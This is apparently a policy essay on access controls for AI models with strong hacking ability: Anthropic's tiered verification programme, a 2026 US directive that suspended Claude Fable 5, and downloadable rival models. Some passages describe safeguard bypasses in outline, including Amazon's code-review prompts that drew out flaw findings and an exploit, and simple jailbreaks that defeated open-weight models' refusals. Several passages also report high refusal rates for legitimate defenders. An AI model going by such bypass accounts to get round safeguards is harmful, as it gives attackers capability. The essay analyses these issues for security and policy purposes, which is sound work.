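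Still, Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. Finding flaws has become easier than confirming and repairing them, and volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. Keeping a model from attackers for six months helps only if defenders use that time to repair flaws. The project shows that selected users can do a great deal of useful work with a restricted model, but it is unclear how many attacks the restriction prevented, because there is no comparable period in which everyone had Mythos.

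### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic had a scheme with a single level of access, which loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved security workers. On 6 October 2026 it replaced the single level with three tiers and added the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company did this because the cautious safeguards on its generally available models block most security work, which defenders need done. Anyone can still use those models to review code or patch known flaws.

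| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, aircraft software and bank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
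| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, longer at present | None |

According to Anthropic, extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and a few other activities are off limits at every tier. The tiers affect only the security safeguards, so a penetration tester gets no extra help with biology. In Anthropic's newest release, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The vetting therefore decides which safeguards apply to a customer, much as it did with the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

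The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company's own testing team has to show, for example, that the company has a recognised security certificate, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and that the team has relevant qualifications or published work. A testing firm can instead point to an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Firms must also declare that they carry out background checks and use devices and accounts they control.

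Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each applicant in collaboration with the US government. The help pages don't name the government body involved, list its criteria or say who makes the final decision. The government appears to have considerable influence, since an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company is working with it to increase the number of eligible organisations in the US and abroad. The government had already shown in June that it could use an export directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5. Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for the current models.

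The same version lists reasons for turning an organisation down. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capability on. A government's own red team may still apply for Red Team Access.

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to work for clients, and how much it may offer them depends on how close they get to the model:

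- In a managed service, the firm's staff use the model and give the client a finished report or repaired code. Anthropic accepts applications for this.
- In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products, provided that it can retain the data.
- In an unconstrained product, clients can give the model their own instructions. Anthropic doesn't yet allow this at all.

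If a vetted firm could sell chat access to anyone, its customers would get the less restricted model without being vetted themselves. OpenAI is stricter about its ordinary tiers. Customers may use them only internally, and OpenAI refers firms that serve outside clients to a separate partner programme.

### Matching the user to the subject

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more detailed version of the same idea. Users would verify facts about themselves, such as who employs them. Classifiers would assign each answer to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the service would deliver the answer only if the user's credentials matched that category. A virologist could then discuss dangerous viruses but would still face the ordinary safeguards on computer attacks, and the reverse would be true for a penetration tester.

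Current programmes already do a crude version of this. Anthropic has separate verification programmes for security and life sciences, and a user approved for security work still faces the biology safeguards. Wybitul's categories could be much narrower, which should reduce false positives because a service could give a user access to one subject without opening the whole field.

Wybitul acknowledges that the proposal leaves open how to verify people, which categories to use, and how to build classifiers that recognise those categories. Someone must decide, for example, whether a nurse counts as qualified for virology or whether a student needs a supervisor's approval, and the answers would have to work in countries with different licensing systems. Narrow categories also give an attacker more boundaries to exploit, since a harmful plan can draw on several subjects that each look harmless.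 Matching users to subjects also doesn't reveal their purpose, so a virologist with bad intentions would still qualify for access.

### Who is left out

People who work alone lose most under the present rules. Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers, although independent researchers find many of the flaws that large firms miss. A certified penetration tester who works alone can get Defense Access as an individual, but it doesn't cover penetration testing. Setting up a company helps only if the company has an accreditation or a recent discovery in its own name, because the route for small firms requires two certified testers and a year of registration.

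Anthropic can reply that much independent work doesn't need the higher tiers. Defense Access is open to bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Maintainers can also get help without passing a check for looser safeguards. Anthropic scans open-source projects for free, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. This is a good answer for maintainers, but it doesn't help the lone tester whose clients want a realistic attack.

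The related complaint about established firms is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, in an industry where firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Some of the published criteria favour already prominent firms. For instance, OpenAI considers how well an applicant could strengthen the wider security field, and a large supplier with thousands of customers will look better on that measure than a new one.

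Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it vets. It sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, and which now runs on Mythos 5.2. A rival can't yet let its customers write their own instructions in a product that runs on the same model. There are sound security reasons for the restriction, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of a rule that also protects its own sales. Shevlane answers the general worry by arguing that structured access doesn't require developers to make the decisions, because outside bodies could make them or governments could regulate them. So far only Anthropic's top tier comes close to this, and there the government works with the company in private. A published standard and an independent appeal would address the complaint much better.

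### Privacy and stolen accounts

Users who get looser filters are also monitored more closely. *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes this as an exchange. The monitoring might matter little for most software, but a security team's requests can contain its private code and descriptions of unrepaired flaws. Anyone who stole records of those requests would have a list of flaws to exploit.

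Mythos models require 30 days of data retention by default. Some customers have an exemption, and Anthropic plans a system that would automatically monitor data kept in the customer's own storage. That would remove much of the objection to retention for large organisations, but it wouldn't help an individual who doesn't want to send a passport and a selfie to an AI company. Monitoring is the only check that continues after approval, so a company that kept no records would have to trust every approved user indefinitely.

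Stolen accounts can undermine these access controls, so OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their sign-in rules. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys and makes it harder to take over an account through a stolen email address or phone number. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required hardware keys for all individual Daybreak accounts. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires the keys that programs use to log in to expire within seven days, and from 15 December it won't allow such keys there at all.

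These measures make theft harder but can't rule it out, and the risk grows with the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year. An organisation with 25 accounts would have a 2.5% chance of losing at least one, and an organisation with 75 would have about a 7% chance. Among 200 organisations with 25 accounts each, at least one theft would be almost certain. If hundreds of thousands of organisations need access, as Anthropic expects, the developer has to plan for some thieves getting in and concentrate on noticing them quickly.

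Shared accounts are a different problem because the owner cooperates. Both companies forbid customers to share their access, and Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher tiers. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit. This gives administrators a good reason to count users, but an approved employee can still run requests for a friend. Organisations also declare their own compliance with many of the security duties, and the help pages don't describe any inspection to confirm it.

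### Legitimate work that is still blocked

Tiered access is meant to reduce the number of defenders who get refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates with leading models. But approved users can still be refused. Anthropic warns its approved users to expect some blocks on work that their tier allows, and in OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for its most trusted users at the time, completed little more than half of the advanced requests.

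The application process can also wrongly reject eligible applicants. An earlier Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, said the company expected this to happen and offered an appeal, but did not estimate how often. A wrongly rejected hospital may lose far more than an approved user who has to rephrase a question, because the rejection affects every request of that kind until the hospital applies again.

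To judge either programme by the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, we would need to know how many people applied, how many were approved, how many rejections were mistakes, and how many approved users then did something harmful. The companies' help pages and full announcements of these tiers give none of these figures, nor the number of stolen or shared accounts the companies have found. OpenAI does publish completion rates, which measure how much approved users gain, but the harm that the checks prevent remains unmeasured. Both companies could publish at least the number of applications and withdrawals without helping an attacker.

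### Why security work suits identity checks

Users are easier to check in computer security than they would be in most fields. The field has professional certificates, accredited firms and a public catalogue that credits people for the flaws they find. Nearly every system has an owner who can give or refuse permission for a test. The riskiest requests also come from a fairly small group of specialists, so most customers never need to be checked. When the checks work, each approved specialist may protect many other people.

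Vetting applicants is still an imperfect way to tell whether a use is legitimate. Credit for discovering a flaw proves skill, but a criminal may have the same skill, and the most important permission is for a particular target on a particular day. Even so, a developer who knows the applicant's employer, record and field of work can guess much more accurately than a classifier given only the request.

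Ordinary online publishing offers hardly any such evidence. There is no register of people entitled to write a blog post, and they usually don't need anyone's permission. The garden-tool company has a registration number and a real address, so it would easily pass an identity check, but its agent could still publish a false claim about the gardener. A shop that posts fake reviews of its rivals may also be a registered business. Some of the people least willing to show a passport have good reasons. For example, an employee may want to expose a dangerous practice at work without losing their job.

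A check on who may use a model to write would also burden a much larger share of users to stop a few, because almost everybody who uses a language model asks it to write something. Those few could switch to another model, since a great many models can write a convincing post, whereas few can find an unknown flaw in a web browser. Identity checks could make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts for a campaign of fake posts, because passports are harder to get in bulk than email addresses. But a campaign can generate all its text from one account with a model provider and post it from thousands of accounts on other sites, so the identity checks would have to take place on those sites.

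## What happened when a government decided who could use a model?

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use their most capable models. The US government then invited developers to submit models for review, and ten days later it ordered one developer to cut off every foreign user.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

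The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered
- let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- choose those trusted partners together with the government.

Trusted partners get a model early so they can use it to secure important systems. The order also directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

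The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model, so a developer could ignore the framework without breaking any rule in it. But the order left departments' existing powers under other laws intact, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a letter from the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter told it to stop any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific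 details of the concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The directive led to a general shutdown, although, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, it didn't order one. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so the company turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. A passport check like those in the verification programmes would have been far too slow for a model that the company said it had released to hundreds of millions of people.

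The government stopped Fable 5 three days after its release, which was possible only because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Undoing the decision took 19 days, and the public got the model back on 1 July. Anthropic mentions no deadline for the government to justify or review the order in either of its two accounts.

### The Amazon report

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what alarmed the government. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

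The letter didn't explain why this justified a suspension, but a case is easy to make. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep that ability from the public, so a hole in them matters more than one in a weaker model's safeguards. Three days after the release, it was too early to be sure how far this hole went. Officials had been worried since the spring. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had made a cyber weapon. Sacks complained that this had frightened everyone but accepted that there was "some truth to it", according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest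 ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. As it understood the technique, it essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which is everyday work for defenders. Anthropic ran the same tasks on less capable models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of forbidden work. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no leading developer could release anything.

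Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reached much the same view. He had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, and that the action was foolish if the United States wanted to stay ahead of China.

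These comparisons show what the technique had produced, but not what else it could have produced with more effort. Anthropic was also an interested party. Its first statement, on 12 June, described a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws. It left out the exploit, which appears only in the 30 June account.

Even so, the evidence favours Anthropic on the main point. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the original safeguards, which had prompted the order.

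The shutdown does badly on the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It took the model away from every legitimate user, while an attacker who only wanted what the Amazon researchers got could have used another model the same evening. The tradeoff would have been very different if the technique had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, because an attacker would then have had no equally good substitute. The right decision therefore depended on what the technique unlocked, which experts could test, but the government acted before they had finished. A short suspension with a deadline for the tests would have been much easier to defend.

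### Two releases to approved customers

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. OpenAI announced the same day that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first go only to a small group of partners approved by the administration. There were about 20 of them, and OpenAI didn't name any.

The administration asked OpenAI for the restriction, and OpenAI agreed without a directive from the Commerce Department. The request must have been hard to refuse after what had happened to OpenAI's rival two weeks earlier. OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. But it accepted that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and cited this as a reason for a phased release. It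 also said that this kind of government access process shouldn't become the "long-term default", and that it expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

The two companies objected to different things. OpenAI didn't want government-approved customer lists to last. Anthropic had said in its first statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute and through a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts. It complained that the directive met none of these conditions.

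A list of 20 customers is far more precise than a rule about nationality, because someone has at least considered each name. But a list that short is unlikely to include a small hospital or a person who maintains open-source software alone.

### What Anthropic promised

The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had worked with it to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

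The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests it knew were probably innocent, as a safety margin, and it considered the Amazon technique a small breach of that margin. Programmers therefore got more false positives so that Fable 5 would refuse something Haiku 4.5 could still do. But the classifier was a much narrower remedy than the directive, and everyone else could use the model again.

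Anthropic published four commitments along with the news:

1. Government partners will get early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, together with the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
2. The company will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and notify the government, and will share its reports on threats before publishing them.
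3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It doesn't say whether the government made any of them a condition for lifting the controls.

Another proposal addresses the disagreement over the Amazon report more directly. Developers and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on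 the first two. The other scores are harder to guess, since it takes little skill to write a request to read and fix some code. An agreed scale would still have given officials more to consult on 12 June than the fact that a bypass existed.

### Why export law reaches a chatbot

US export controls cover technical information as well as physical goods. Emailing controlled drawings to a factory abroad is an export, and showing them to a foreign colleague in California can count as one too. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export, and it explains how an order under export law could cover people inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

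The law could apply to an AI model in at least two ways. The first is through the weights, which resemble an ordinary export because a company either sends the file abroad or doesn't. The Biden administration proposed controls on weights in January 2025. When a company instead serves a model to users abroad, it keeps the weights where they are and sends only the answers.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answers can be exports too. Export control rules define controlled information by its content, for instance whether someone needs it to design or produce a weapon, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around any safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as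 controlled in at least one category of defence equipment, although the testers didn't build anything to check that the answers were correct.

The law exempts published information, and much of what a model writes is already public. But a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, and a private answer to one user isn't a publication. On Just Security's reading, the exporter is most likely the company that built the model and gave the user access. Civil liability is strict, so showing that a user tricked the model doesn't automatically clear the company.

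### Why it fits a served model badly

A firm that ships a machine tool has one product to classify and one buyer to check, so it can spend weeks finding out whether it needs a licence. A model writes something new for every user, and an expert may need hours to decide whether a single piece of technical information is controlled. The answer also depends on who receives it. Just Security gives the example of information that a Canadian in Canada may receive without a licence. The same information might require a licence for a South African in the United States and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. The model's developer can't reliably tell these people apart, because users can hide their identity and give a false location.

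Business customers make this even harder. The developer may not know who the woman on the clinic's website is, let alone her nationality. The garden-tool company's agent runs automatically on Monday mornings, so there is no person making the request to check, and a foreign employee may read the result an hour later. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool, automated workflow and agent that could call the two models. It singled out software that automatically switches to the latest model, because a firm could be using Fable 5 without having chosen to.

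The directive covered all access to both models, so nobody had to classify answers. But this lost most of the precision of export law. A Portuguese student who wanted help with an essay fell under the same restriction as a foreign spy who wanted an exploit. Nationality is also a poor predictor of whether someone intends to break into a computer. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5, while Glasswing partners abroad and Anthropic's foreign engineers would have lost theirs.

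Export law works better inside a company. Universities and defence firms have long used what Just Security calls technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access logs, training and regular audits. An AI company could do the same for its foreign employees, because it knows who they are, but it couldn't set up such a plan in a few hours on a Friday evening.

The law also lets the Commerce Department relax controls on an item when something comparable is available from foreign sources, which is essentially the objection Stamos raised. This provision would have suited the case, but officials apply it to one specific item at a time, and Congress and the agencies didn't write it for systems that can produce new controlled information on request. Just Security therefore recommends concentrating on the most sensitive subjects and taking foreign models into account from the start.

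### The framework and the trusted partners

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Glasswing and Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also includes a denial from a White House official, who said that the White House doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases. These statements could both be true, since the administration could control which customers get early access without formally approving the release, though the distinction makes little difference to a company that wants access.

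The agencies finished the voluntary framework, which covers tests of a model's hacking abilities, by their deadline of 1 August. It arrived a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. After a meeting with technology companies on 4 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models.

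CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House still hadn't released the framework in September. A coalition from the left and the right was calling for its publication. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy also favoured large companies, because they had been able to read the rules and most open-source developers had not.

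The confusion was worst over trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, although companies didn't know how to get it. Early access gives a bank or a software firm time to repair its systems, and may also give it a lead over its competitors. A rejected applicant can't tell which requirement it failed to meet. It also can't rely on the June order in court, because the order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government.

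### Where the arrangements stood in December

On 29 September six AI companies signed a separate, voluntary accord with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and leaving the companies to police themselves. The government's tone had changed strikingly since June, when it took a model off the market.

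In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found that trusted-partner status still had no public criteria. It also criticised the role of the NSA's director, who both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology should publish criteria for partners, and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should check the assessments. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. This extra check would take time, but the agencies would still make the final decision.

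There is a fair argument for keeping the test itself secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on published questions and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. That argument doesn't apply to the criteria for partners, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a water company must serve a certain number of people to qualify.

CAISI had meanwhile become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the government changed its official term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the unclassified tests of their models, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But in November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing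 its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department.

This weakens the most useful check available in June. CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards was one of the few pieces of evidence that came from neither Anthropic nor the officials who wanted the model suspended, though it reached the public through Anthropic. Without published tests, outsiders will find it hard to tell a sound security decision from a political one. Some people already suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI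 in war.

Some companies now want the government to have more power over releases. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for legally required government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for independent experts to assess models alongside the government. A legal duty to submit to tests would remove doubt about whether a White House request is really voluntary. But it would make a wrong decision harder for a developer to resist, so the government would need to give written reasons, set a time limit on any suspension and allow an appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

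## Do access controls still work when similar models can be downloaded?

Every access control described so far works only if the developer keeps the model's weights private. In June the US government could take Claude Mythos 5 away from its users because nobody could download it. Six months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model, performs about as well in simulated cyberattacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three simulated networks, the hardest of which neither model completed. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, published the weights in November, so no government can now take it away from users.

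### What a developer gives up

A developer that serves a model can correct a mistake, as Anthropic did in June when it trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so it permanently loses monitoring, classifiers and account bans. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that these safeguards all require control over access. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but anyone with the weights can train it further to remove them. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users won't have the skill or the motive to do this, and worry mainly about determined attackers.

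Attackers often don't need to retrain the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks but answered after a few more attempts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help develop exploits despite its safeguards, although it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai released its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the two governments' results for earlier models support the same conclusion.

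The developer can't see how people use a downloaded model, so evidence of misuse has to come from victims and investigators, who often can't tell which tool produced an attack. Attackers can also experiment on an open-weight model in private and find weaknesses that similar closed models share, according to Bengio and colleagues. Releasing an open-weight model can therefore weaken the controls on other companies' models.

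Legitimate users benefit from the permanence of downloaded models. A hospital that runs one can rely on it, because no provider can alter or withdraw it. Its model would have kept working when Fable 5 went offline for 19 days in June.

Weights can also become public without anyone deciding to release them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief could get a more capable model than any developer has published, and defenders might have no warning.

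### How far behind are downloadable models?

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take an open-weight model's score, find the first public closed model that reached it, and count the time between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for general ability with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Epoch AI uses its own index, the ECI, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of the ECI for computer security. AISI gives models 70 short security tasks and asks them to attack simulated networks from start to finish. AISI estimates that one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours.

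| Ability | Measure | Date | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | ECI | October 2025 | Average of the leaders | 3 months |
| General | ECI | May 2026 | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| General | Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Cyber | AISI's internal tests | January–September 2025 | Several | 6–10 months |
| Cyber | AISI's tasks and networks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
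| Cyber | Cyber ECI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cyber | AISI's new networks | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The last figure is the time from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the publication of Kimi's weights. AISI concludes that the gap in cyber capabilities has broadly held since July. The cyber gap seems longer than the general gap, but the measures differ too much for an exact comparison.

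The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. A short gap in time can also hide a large difference in ability. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. These comparisons also cover only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

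The gap matters only for work that needs the latest abilities, so restricting the best model buys no time against fake reviews.

### What defenders can do with the time

Project Glasswing is a test of how long a head start an access control gives defenders. Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On that evidence, the head start lasted less than five months, shorter than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had expected. Barry's figure implies a somewhat longer head start.

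Once a comparable model can be downloaded, its price is unlikely to stop anyone from using it. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the downloadable DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices.

Defenders can use a head start to find flaws, repair them and deliver the repairs to users. Delivery can be the dangerous step for open-source software such as the Firefox browser, because an attacker can study the code of a repair and work out the flaw before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A project that finds thousands of flaws but delivers its updates slowly may therefore help attackers.

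Some preparations work even against flaws that nobody has found. A company can require a second proof of identity at login, divide its network so that an intruder can't reach everything, and keep backups offline. These measures help whichever model the attacker has, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-related threats.

Some evidence suggests that defenders used the time, but it doesn't show that they used enough of it. Glasswing found flaws far faster than anyone repaired them, at least in the open-source software that outsiders can check. By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

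A wave of critical flaw disclosures known as "Black October" followed later that month. Lambert (2026) revisited the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and wrote that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise. He thought that repair work had sped up, and he took reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. That may be right, but we would also expect disclosures to rise if attackers were forcing defenders to catch up. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence too, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer.

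### Marginal risk

Marginal risk counts only the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools, so a model with dangerous capabilities can still be low-risk to release. Anthropic reasoned this way in June when it argued that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other public models. The same reasoning often favours openness. If three good models are already available to download, a fourth of similar ability adds little danger, and its developer has little reason to withhold it from hospitals and universities.

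A new model should be compared with the best tool that a misuser could actually obtain the day before its release. Mythos Preview could already do roughly what GLM-5.3 could, but few attackers had access to it. The closest downloadable rival in general ability was Kimi K3. It scored 32.2% in a joint British and American government test of cyber skills, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). On these figures, GLM-5.3 probably added a good deal to what misusers could do, though an equal model released a month later would have added much less.

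Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound over successive releases. Suppose each of ten releases lets attackers do 5% more damage than the one before. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but after the tenth release attackers could do 63% more damage than before the first.

One remedy is to compare each release with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with the previous model. This shows the accumulated change but not which developer is responsible for it, and the comparison has to allow for defences that have improved since that date.

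### The strongest case for each side

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model far more closely than one available only through a developer's service. Even AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Anyone with the weights can check the developer's claims, whereas the developer of a hosted model can decide which researchers get access and what they may do.

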